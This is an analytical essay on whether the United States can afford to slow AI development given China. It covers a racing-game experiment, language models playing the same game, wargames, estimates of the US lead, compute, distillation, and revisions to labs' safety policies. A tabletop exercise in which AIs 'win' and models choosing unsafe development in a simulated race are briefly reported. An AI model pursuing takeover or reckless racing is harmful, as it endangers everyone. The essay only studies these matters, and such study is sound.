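Each participant played a company competing with one rival for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

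A winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, while the loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

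For players who never change their choice, the expected earnings in units are:

| Maximum risk | Each player, if both always choose Safe | Each player, if both always choose Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

A player who always chooses Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe gets 5.4 units in all three groups. So in the 10% group, Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does, while in the 60% and 90% groups a player earns the most by matching the rival's choice, as in a trust dilemma.

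But players can choose again each round, which makes Safe play harder to sustain because it tempts them to play Unsafe in a few rounds rather than all of them. Someone who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always plays Safe finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that single choice carries a less than 7% chance of a setback and raises the expected payoff from 59 units to about 103.

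### Two predictions that failed

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general taste for risk would help explain how often they chose Unsafe. To measure that taste, the researchers had each participant pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin toss for 2 or 70.

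Neither prediction held. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played the race.

This is some evidence against the idea that competitors will hold back once the danger is great enough. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always chose Safe could expect to earn almost nine times as much as two who always chose Unsafe, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who copy whichever strategies earn most. When those players respond strongly to differences in earnings, Unsafe play falls from nearly universal at a maximum risk of 60% to almost none at 90%. The researchers had to make the simulated players much more erratic to approximate what people did.

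The researchers added the 10% group later, after noticing that people were not behaving as the original model predicted. Unsafe play was higher in that group, at 64%, and the difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison. But the groups also differed in other ways, which weakens that result. About 69% of the people in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group, and the researchers collected the two groups' data months apart. The difference was no longer significant once they controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

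### Copying the rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in how people played. They ran regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, leaving out the first round because there were no previous moves to react to.

The clearest pattern was that participants tended to copy their rival's previous choice. If the rival had chosen Unsafe in the last round, the odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high (coefficients of 0.61 to 0.64 in the fullest regressions). A participant who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would therefore choose it about 65% of the time. Participants who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

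The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This was barely significant (p = 0.048) in the regression that controlled for first-round choices and not significant (p = 0.113) in the one that didn't. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Earlier experiments on contests give some independent support to the idea that falling behind encourages risk-taking, since people often took more risks when they had little chance of winning.

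Results like these are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been, because a researcher who looks for patterns afterwards can try many variables and regressions instead of testing one hypothesis stated in advance. At the usual threshold, about one in twenty tests of a non-existent effect will come out significant by luck. The result on being ahead, which is significant in one version and not in another, could easily be luck of this kind.

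The finding that players copy each other is more believable. It appears in all the main regressions, and decades of experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma have found similar copying. But the regression the researchers planned in advance, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, gives a coefficient of only 0.28, which narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057).

It's also unclear how much of the copying is a reaction to the rival's latest move. Two players who both got into the habit of playing Unsafe early on would produce the same association without reacting to each other in later rounds. An experimenter could distinguish reaction from habit by pairing people with a computer that chose its moves at random. And a participant who does copy an Unsafe move may do so out of fear of falling behind, out of annoyance, or because they have learned that playing Unsafe works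 well.

If people do copy, that supports the fear that one reckless competitor makes others reckless. But it also means that a Safe move makes a Safe reply more likely, which is what Lifland hopes for in proposing that the United States pause first and then negotiate. People who expect China to exploit an American slowdown can point out that many participants chose Unsafe even after a Safe move. The experiment's conditions were also unusually good for copying, because each player saw the other's move, progress and accumulated risk after every round, whereas governments see far less of each other's AI projects.

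### Why the game is safer for losers than the world would be

The biggest difference between this game and the race people worry about is that only the winner of the game can be harmed, whereas losing control of a very powerful AI would probably harm everyone.

In the game, deliberately losing the race can be a good strategy. When the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe and then switches to Unsafe stays half a step behind for the rest of the race. This player earns 16.6 units over nine rounds, with no risk of losing them. If both players always choose Unsafe, each can expect only 6.8 units. This strategy would not protect a country from a global catastrophe, which would harm the loser of the race too.

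The risk of a shared catastrophe might make people more careful, because they would endanger someone else as well as themselves. It might also make them less careful, because holding back would no longer protect them from a reckless rival, as in Tan's model of two states about to deploy AGI. The experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

Participants also had little at stake. They got £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5, and people may gamble for fun with sums that small. A president deciding whether to risk human extinction has advisers, months to think, and far more to lose, which may well lead to more caution. But leaders in an arms race also have generals and domestic rivals pressing them to race.

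Finally, players could restrain only themselves. They couldn't talk, sign an agreement, call in an inspector or damage the other company, and no government could impose a limit on both companies. The experiment therefore provides evidence about one developer's restraint, but very little about a common rule or damage to a developer. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns in later experiments. Until someone does, we don't know whether such measures would stop people from copying each other's Unsafe moves.

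### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the rules of the game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), whose authors also include Fernández Domingos and Han. Each model played both companies in 30 races. The researchers then compared the first five rounds of each race with those of the human players.

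People chose Unsafe 56% of the time in those rounds. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. The incentives were identical, so they can't explain why one model chose Unsafe nearly five times as often as another.

The models also reacted differently to the size of the danger. The table shows the share of Unsafe choices over whole races, except that the figures for people leave out the first round. Each figure for a model comes from only ten races.

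| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the risk, choosing Unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. The Gemini models also chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, as most theories of racing predict, but they still chose it more than half of the time at 90%.

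GPT-5.4-nano looks almost human in the table, which shows how misleading an average can be. Pham and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each player's next move from a few facts about the race. For people, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the weight in its predictions. For GPT-5.4-nano it accounted for 7%, so the model arrived at a similar average without much sign of copying. (The human figure is not fresh evidence of copying, because it comes from the same 2024–25 experiment, and the program predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance.)

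People also differed far more from one another than runs of the same model did. The researchers sorted all the races into eleven common patterns of play. People's races fell into all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two.

The wording of the instructions strongly affected how the models played. Pham and colleagues sometimes told a model that its company's chief executive had a certain attitude to risk, on a six-point scale from very cautious to very bold. Going from very cautious to very bold raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the taste for risk that the researchers had measured beforehand made almost no difference. The two results aren't really comparable, since the models were following an instruction and the people weren't, but they show how easily someone running such a simulation could get whatever result they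 wanted.

The models also may not have understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in only one model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, which was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The larger models probably do much better. Still, most of the seven are small, cheap versions, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

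Adding competitors had no consistent effect. In races between three, four and five copies of GPT-5-nano, the rate of Unsafe play was 16%, 27% and 22%, respectively. For GPT-5.4-nano, the rates were 84%, 87% and 84%. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that more competitors mean less safety, but these figures are a poor test of that prediction because a larger group also changes the payoff of each choice and the length of the instructions.

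Without any instruction about the executive's attitude, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when last (33%) than when leading (20%). With the boldest instructions, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%). The reversal may arise simply because a player who has already chosen Unsafe more often is more likely to be in front. Comparisons between leading and trailing human players have the same problem.

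These results are a reason for caution about using language models to forecast a race between real companies. In *agi multi agent alignment simulation*, a small project, Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models each play the company that made them, and compete for computing power, money and influence under US–China rivalry. But a model made by OpenAI has no special knowledge of what OpenAI's board would do. If a sentence about the chief executive's temperament can change a model's choices by more than 50 points, the outcome of such a simulation may depend mostly on how its designers describe the companies.

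### Wargames with governments

Wargames include much that the experiments leave out, because people play governments as well as companies and can negotiate, impose trade bans and threaten war. But each session is different, and organisers run too few under identical conditions to compare one policy with another.

The best-known simulation game about AI is Intelligence Rising. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a game takes four to five hours and usually has four teams, which represent governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts to make it much shorter had failed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also built an online version but learn more from in-person games. One lesson they draw is that AI could develop in wildly different ways.

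TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* opens with a game session in Paris played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China to hold back Chinese AI. The moderator told the players that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely, and the game, set in 2026, soon came close to a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

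This illustrates how an attempt to slow a rival could backfire. The players' decision is also mild evidence that people with experience of government find such a step tempting. But the claim that an invasion had become more likely came from the moderator, so it reflects what the game's designers believe about China. The designers also want to make players aware of catastrophic risks from AI, and they put the teams in conditions that resemble a race from the start, so it isn't surprising that the teams race.

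Other exercises are mainly about planning. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants work through an AI crisis that threatens American security or the American economy, with someone playing the National Security Advisor. The exercises are meant to show how the United States should prepare, and they can reveal gaps in its plans, but they are a much weaker guide to what Chinese leaders would do. The White House also held a simulation in 2022, when Jake Sullivan was national security adviser. According to *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, it covered trade wars, real wars and the possible arrival of AGI in an arms race with China, but the results are classified.

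Two sessions of an AI Futures tabletop exercise come closest to the question of slowing down. In one, the American government was competent and very worried about losing control of AI. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had the competent and worried government, and the other players behaved as generally expected. The AIs won that session easily because China had much less leverage than the United States.

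In the second session, China wanted to stop, contrary to the usual objection to a slowdown, but this made little difference because it could not get the others to stop too. Two games are very weak evidence, and the scenario set in advance how worried each government would be. The players could therefore explore what a frightened Chinese government might achieve, but could not find out whether the real one is frightened.

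## Measurements: the American lead and the price of slowing down

Amodei would let American companies slow down only by as much as their lead over China, so applying his rule requires an estimate of that lead. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Others put the gap at two months or almost nothing, and a politician who wanted a different answer could cite those instead.

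### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores on dozens of benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single index. Every model to top the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average, in data that run to about the end of 2025.

The gap narrowed and then widened again. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank report from October 2026, gives approximate readings from Epoch's chart: 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and 9 points by November 2025. A straight line through the first two figures would have put China in the lead by the spring of 2025.

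CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's testing body, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and models the chance of a correct answer as 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). It finds the values that best fit the results, then checks when American models reached the same ability. V4 scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The odds of solving a given task were about 13 times as high for GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, as for V4, so if V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 had about a 93% chance.

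By DeepSeek's own results, V4 was about two months behind, and most of the difference from CAISI's estimate of eight months comes from the choice of tests. V4 matched GPT-5.5 on one public mathematics contest, with 96%, and scored 90% to GPT-5.5's 96% on a well-known science test. It did much worse on two tests whose questions aren't public, scoring 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on abstract puzzles and 44% to 78% on rewriting software in another programming language. Developers can train, deliberately or not, on questions that circulate on the internet. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, so eight months is the better estimate.

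Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, raised the same problem. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, and K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. SCSP reports that K3 scored 158 on Epoch's index and Fable 5 scored 163. Epoch AI found that leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, which would put K3 a little over four months behind Fable 5. That conversion is uncertain, because Epoch AI also calculates that the best open-weight models have been eight points and four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. At that rate of two points a month, K3 would be only two and a half months behind.

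K3 was much further behind at hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave models 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser to exploit. K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. These tests were preliminary, but a general index may understate the American lead where it matters most, because hacking is the clearest case in which being first could do lasting damage.

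The smallest gap, 2.7%, comes from Stanford University's AI Index, according to Caixin Global (2026). That figure is based on Arena, a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that the gap was 17% in 2023. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3% and called it the lowest on record.

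A percentage on such a scale means very little. If the leader had 1,500 points, a 2.7% gap would be about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answers about 56% of the time. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, a smaller, cheaper version, about as often, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Voters probably ask too few hard questions to tell the best model from a good one.

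People who follow the two industries give looser figures. In April, Kyle Chan told a House committee that top Chinese models were "several months or more" behind (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). In July, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the average gap at six to nine months (reported in Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

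Nearly all of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Companies also have unreleased models, so the true lead could be longer or shorter than any of these figures.

A month of lead also means a larger gap in capability than it used to. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks nearly four times as long, compared with about twice as long at half the pace.

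In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. If Chinese labs don't get a similar boost, the gap will grow in months as well. If they do, a slowdown of a given length will give up more capability than it would have a year ago.

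### Nine times the computing power

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, thinks the American advantage in compute matters more than the lead in months. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this lets the American lab do research about 1.9 times as fast if the two labs' models are equally good.

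A square-root rule like the one in Gan's economic model gives the same answer, since √3.5 is 1.87. The AI Futures Project expects compute to matter more once AI does most of the research. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites the project's estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. With the same scaling, 3.5 times the compute would make research 2.4 times as fast.

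The American lab could therefore slow down a great deal and still keep up. Even if its Chinese rival used all its compute for research, the American lab could match that research with 29% of its own compute. If it used twice as much compute for research as the rival, its research would move 1.4 times as fast, and it would have 43% of its compute left for safety work, security and serving customers. If the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China.

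Parrack considers three objections to this argument. One is that China might pool its compute in a single project while the United States could not. Parrack replies that if China put half of its compute into research, each American frontier lab could match that with a small fraction of its own, and the United States would still have about 17 times as much compute as China for everything else. That figure assumes that only one lab matches China's effort (9 − 0.5 = 8.5, which is 17 times 0.5), but if four did, the ratio would still be 14.

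The claim about a small fraction is weaker. Suppose China's leading lab has a fifth of the country's compute. An American lab with 3.5 times that lab's compute would have 70% of the Chinese total, and would need about 70% of its own chips to match half of that total. If Chinese compute is this dispersed, a pooled Chinese project could move faster than an American lab that was limiting its own pace, unless American labs pooled their compute too.

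#### If the chip controls fail

Export controls might also fail while American labs were holding back. This is the most serious of the three objections, because China makes so few advanced chips itself. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the total computing power of Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Including other Chinese chipmakers would still leave the total far below Nvidia's, since Huawei had about half of the sales of Chinese-made AI chips in China in 2025, according to market figures Chan cites.

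So much of China's compute must consist of American chips that Chinese companies bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Anthropic points out that the law covers selling a chip but not using it remotely.

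In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, to compare how much compute the United States and China would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without chip smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if the US government let Nvidia sell its advanced chips to China. If the ratio of the leading American lab's compute to the leading Chinese lab's fell from 3.5 in the same proportion as the national ratio, the Chinese lab would have more compute. Combining a slowdown with chip sales would be very bad.

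However, Chan thinks the controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry sooner. Chinese foundries aim to raise their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. The American compute advantage may therefore leave room to slow down for some years, but not indefinitely.

The remaining objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. On Parrack's figures, an American lab that fell level with a Chinese rival could do as much research in one month as the rival does in 1.9, and so pull ahead again. That makes losing the lead less worrying, but it wouldn't undo any damage done while China was ahead. Chinese labs have also stayed within months of American ones despite their shortage of chips, so regaining the lead could be harder than the compute figures suggest.

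### How long a delay the lead allows

Suppose American and Chinese labs would otherwise advance equally fast, and American labs are L months ahead. If American labs slow to a fraction v of full speed, their lead shrinks by 1 − v months every month and disappears after L/(1 − v) months. By then, they are (1 − v) × L/(1 − v) = L months behind where they would have been at full speed.

The fraction v cancels out. A complete stop uses up a six-month lead in six months, half speed in a year, and 90% speed in five years. The total delay is six months in each case, but a gentler slowdown spreads it over a longer period.

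This assumes that Chinese labs keep the same speed whatever American labs do. Let b be the share of Chinese progress that depends on new American progress. Chinese labs then slow to (1 − b) + bv, the gap closes by (1 − b)(1 − v) months every month, and the total delay that would use up the American lead rises to L/(1 − b). With L = 6 and b = 0.5, that delay is 12 months.

That formula is optimistic because, in it, Chinese labs stop getting American help as soon as American labs stop advancing. Chinese labs could go on learning from existing American models. If the help shrinks only as the gap closes, a complete stop can last (L/b) × ln(1/(1 − b)) months. With b = 0.81, the starting value in *Agreements Have a Clock*, this gives about 12 months, which is also Gan's answer.

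Both formulas are illustrations. For a lead of six months, they give:

| Share b of Chinese progress that depends on American labs | Months of delay, if help stops when American progress stops | Months of delay, if help dries up as the gap closes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8.3 |
| 0.75 | 24 | 11.1 |

Each of these delays would use up the entire lead. A government that wanted to keep a three-month lead could delay for half the time shown in the middle column, and for somewhat less than half the time shown in most rows of the last column.

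### How much Chinese progress depends on American labs

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the right question for pacing is what the gap would be if American labs slowed down, rather than the usual one of how many months behind China is. They separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research.

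Distillation and copied ideas belong in b because Chinese labs eventually run out of new things to copy if American labs slow down. Chip smuggling shrinks the American lead but doesn't belong in b. A smuggled chip keeps working whether or not Anthropic trains a new model, so smuggling doesn't make Chinese labs any more likely to slow down when American ones do.

Distillation happens on a large scale. SCSP reports that Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies, which it accuses of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes more than 28 million of those exchanges, made over about six weeks, to operators linked to Alibaba. Anthropic is accusing its own competitors, and nobody has independently checked the counts.

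The volume could be enough to matter. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax, one of the four, may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) from Claude, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model. MiniMax also reportedly switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. If so, MiniMax wanted the newest model in particular, and would lose out if the next one were delayed.

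Observers disagree about how much distillation helps Chinese labs. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) calls it essential to the rise of Chinese models. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) says it is unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese labs can follow so closely. Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, explains that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training but can't replace the whole process.

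Chinese labs also have good ideas of their own. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called some of DeepSeek's innovations "genuinely new" (Fortune, 2025). Analysts cited in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) think distillation is not the only reason the gap is shrinking. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers borrow too, with prominent ones now building products on Chinese open models.

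Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence and from patchy evidence, that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in compute several times smaller but doesn't eliminate it. In one case, a model whose training included distillation outperformed the best open models of its size with one-sixth as many tokens. But distilled models may do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere, and models still have to learn reasoning through their own trial and error.

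#### Two rough estimates

Chhabra has given the only figures that allow a fairly direct estimate of b. He said that the American lead could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, instead of six to nine. Distillation would then have given Chinese labs six to nine months of progress. That would be 25% to 38% of their progress if they gained it over two years, or 33% to 50% if they gained it over 18 months. The two-year and 18-month periods are guesses. Chhabra also had a reason to choose a high figure, because Anthropic wants the government to act against distillation.

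Another estimate comes from compute. If Parrack is right, a Chinese lab relying on its own research would advance at 1/1.9, or 53%, of the American speed. Chinese labs have kept pace, so American labs might be supplying the other 47%. With a six-month lead, this allows a delay of 11 months by the first formula and eight by the second.

This is probably too high, because a lab with less compute can stay a fixed distance behind without any help. If everyone's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a lab with 3.5 times less than its rival will reach the rival's current level in about 11 months. Help from American labs then needs to account only for the difference between that and the measured lag of about seven months.

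A value of b between a quarter and a half therefore seems reasonable. With a six-month lead, American labs could delay by roughly seven to 12 months in total before Chinese labs caught up. That is a little more than a simple reading of Amodei's limit would allow, but far short of the years that Lifland wants.

American companies could keep more of their lead by blocking distillation before slowing down. If b were 0.4 and all of it came from distillation, an effective block would cut Chinese progress to 60% of its present speed. American labs could then slow by the same proportion and keep their lead indefinitely. No one is close to an effective block, though. Chhabra said Anthropic was shutting down "on the order of millions of accounts per week" that facilitate distillation. Toner warns that stricter filters would also stop some legitimate customers, and that companies concentrating on distillation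 could neglect worse threats.

#### Theft

The worst of those threats is theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who has the weights has the model without paying to train it. A leading model's weights probably take up several terabytes, so stealing them would be difficult but possible. The formulas above don't cover theft, because a single theft could erase the lead in a day, however fast American labs were moving.

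None of the cases Toner lists is a theft of model weights. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its methods. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage over files mostly about the company's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American labs. Training methods may be the hardest thing to protect, because an important one can fit in a sentence and a researcher can carry it to a new job.

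Parrack counts this in favour of pacing, since frontier labs are not on course to be secure against a determined government and could use the time to catch up on security. That is a good argument if they do use the time that way. If a lab finished a much better model and then waited without improving its security, a foreign intelligence service might be able to steal the model.

### What lighter rules cost

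Many AI safety rules don't require developers to slow down. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the bills Alexander had in mind, mostly concern publishing a safety policy, testing for dangerous abilities such as making biological weapons, reporting the results and protecting whistleblowers. Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar tests, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allowed $25 million for a company doing the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the tests would add about a thousandth to that cost.

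People at AI labs told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He added another 1% for rules that campaigners were likely to ask for next, such as outside audits. An American model that would have used ten times the compute of China's best would then use 9.8 times as much.

Alexander treats a tenfold compute advantage as worth one to two years. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, a 2% cost from the rules would shorten the lead by three to six days. Even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, the rules would shorten it by one or two months. Letting Nvidia's chips into China would cut the advantage from tenfold to twofold, which by the same conversion would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months. Alexander sympathises with the AI safety movement and the conversion is crude, but a difference this large is hard to attribute to bias.

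His estimate doesn't cover pacing, which uses up calendar time. Over the six model generations in Häggström's calculation, Amodei's proposed waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, compared with 84 days for Anthropic's 14-day waits. The real delay would be shorter if companies could do useful work with older models while they waited. If companies moved a quarter of their research compute to safety, they would progress at 87% of their previous speed under the square-root rule.

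| Measure covering all American developers | Rough cost in American progress |
|---|---|
| Testing and disclosure, at 2% of training cost | 3 to 6 days |
| A quarter of research compute moved to safety | 1.6 months every year |
| 14-day wait after each of six models | up to 3 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each of six models | up to 12 to 18 months |
| *For comparison:* selling advanced chips to China | 8 to 17 months |

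With a six-month lead, the United States could accept the first three waits and stay ahead, at least for a few years. The longer waits could erase the whole lead, unless Chinese progress depends heavily on American labs or the United States gets further ahead in the meantime. If only one company waited, the country would lose much less of its lead.

Some rules might lengthen the American lead. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased weights, and campaigners want chips that governments can locate, which would make smuggling harder. Toner says the safety information most useful to governments, such as test results and a company's reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient, hardly overlaps with trade secrets. Going slower can also save time if it prevents accidents. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed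 OpenAI by weeks to months.

Alexander worries more about rules for the businesses that use AI. Under Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as he describes it, a school or hospital that uses AI to make decisions must assess every year whether the AI might discriminate, and must tell the people affected and let them appeal. A small organisation might decide AI isn't worth the trouble. Such rules could slow the adoption of AI, where China already does well, but they don't show up in any measure of the model gap.

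## Observation: how AI companies behave under competition

Game theorists and economists expect companies in a race to give up some safety to stay ahead. The evidence on whether they do is partial. It includes the safety policies that companies publish and revise, and OpenAI's decisions to stop some of its own training twice in late summer 2026. There is good evidence that competition has weakened companies' safety promises, but much less that it caused that summer's accidents. Nearly all of this evidence is about American companies competing with each other, while the argument about China depends on how competition with China affects them.

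### Promises that depend on rivals

A frontier developer's safety policy lists dangerous abilities a model might have and the precautions the company will take if the model has them. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. Under the old rule, as Semafor summarises it, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain the model would be safe.

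Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME more bluntly that a company had little reason to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, Anthropic argues that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful companies would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up its promise because of competition it expected, not because a reckless rival had already forced it to choose.

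The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it won't commit to following alone. An appendix adds three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead, and that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model, it will delay its own until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
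- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay development if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the rate of progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which suggests that the company has reached or is close to this threshold.

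Many situations fall under neither of the first two commitments. Amodei thinks the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a significant lead. The second commitment doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless. The appendix names no country, but with Chinese models perhaps four to nine months behind, that competitor could easily be Chinese.

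Anthropic has therefore promised very little in the situation that worries people most, a close race in which somebody is reckless. It can still choose to pause in any circumstances, as it added in April after readers found the wording of version 3.0 unclear. But rivals can't rely on that freedom as they could on a promise, and economists who expect one company's caution to spread usually assume that the company has convincingly committed to it.

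From October 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's earlier policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic is therefore not quite right to say that the policy took no account of what other developers did.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions are tighter than Anthropic's, though they concern safeguards, not a pause in training. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it.

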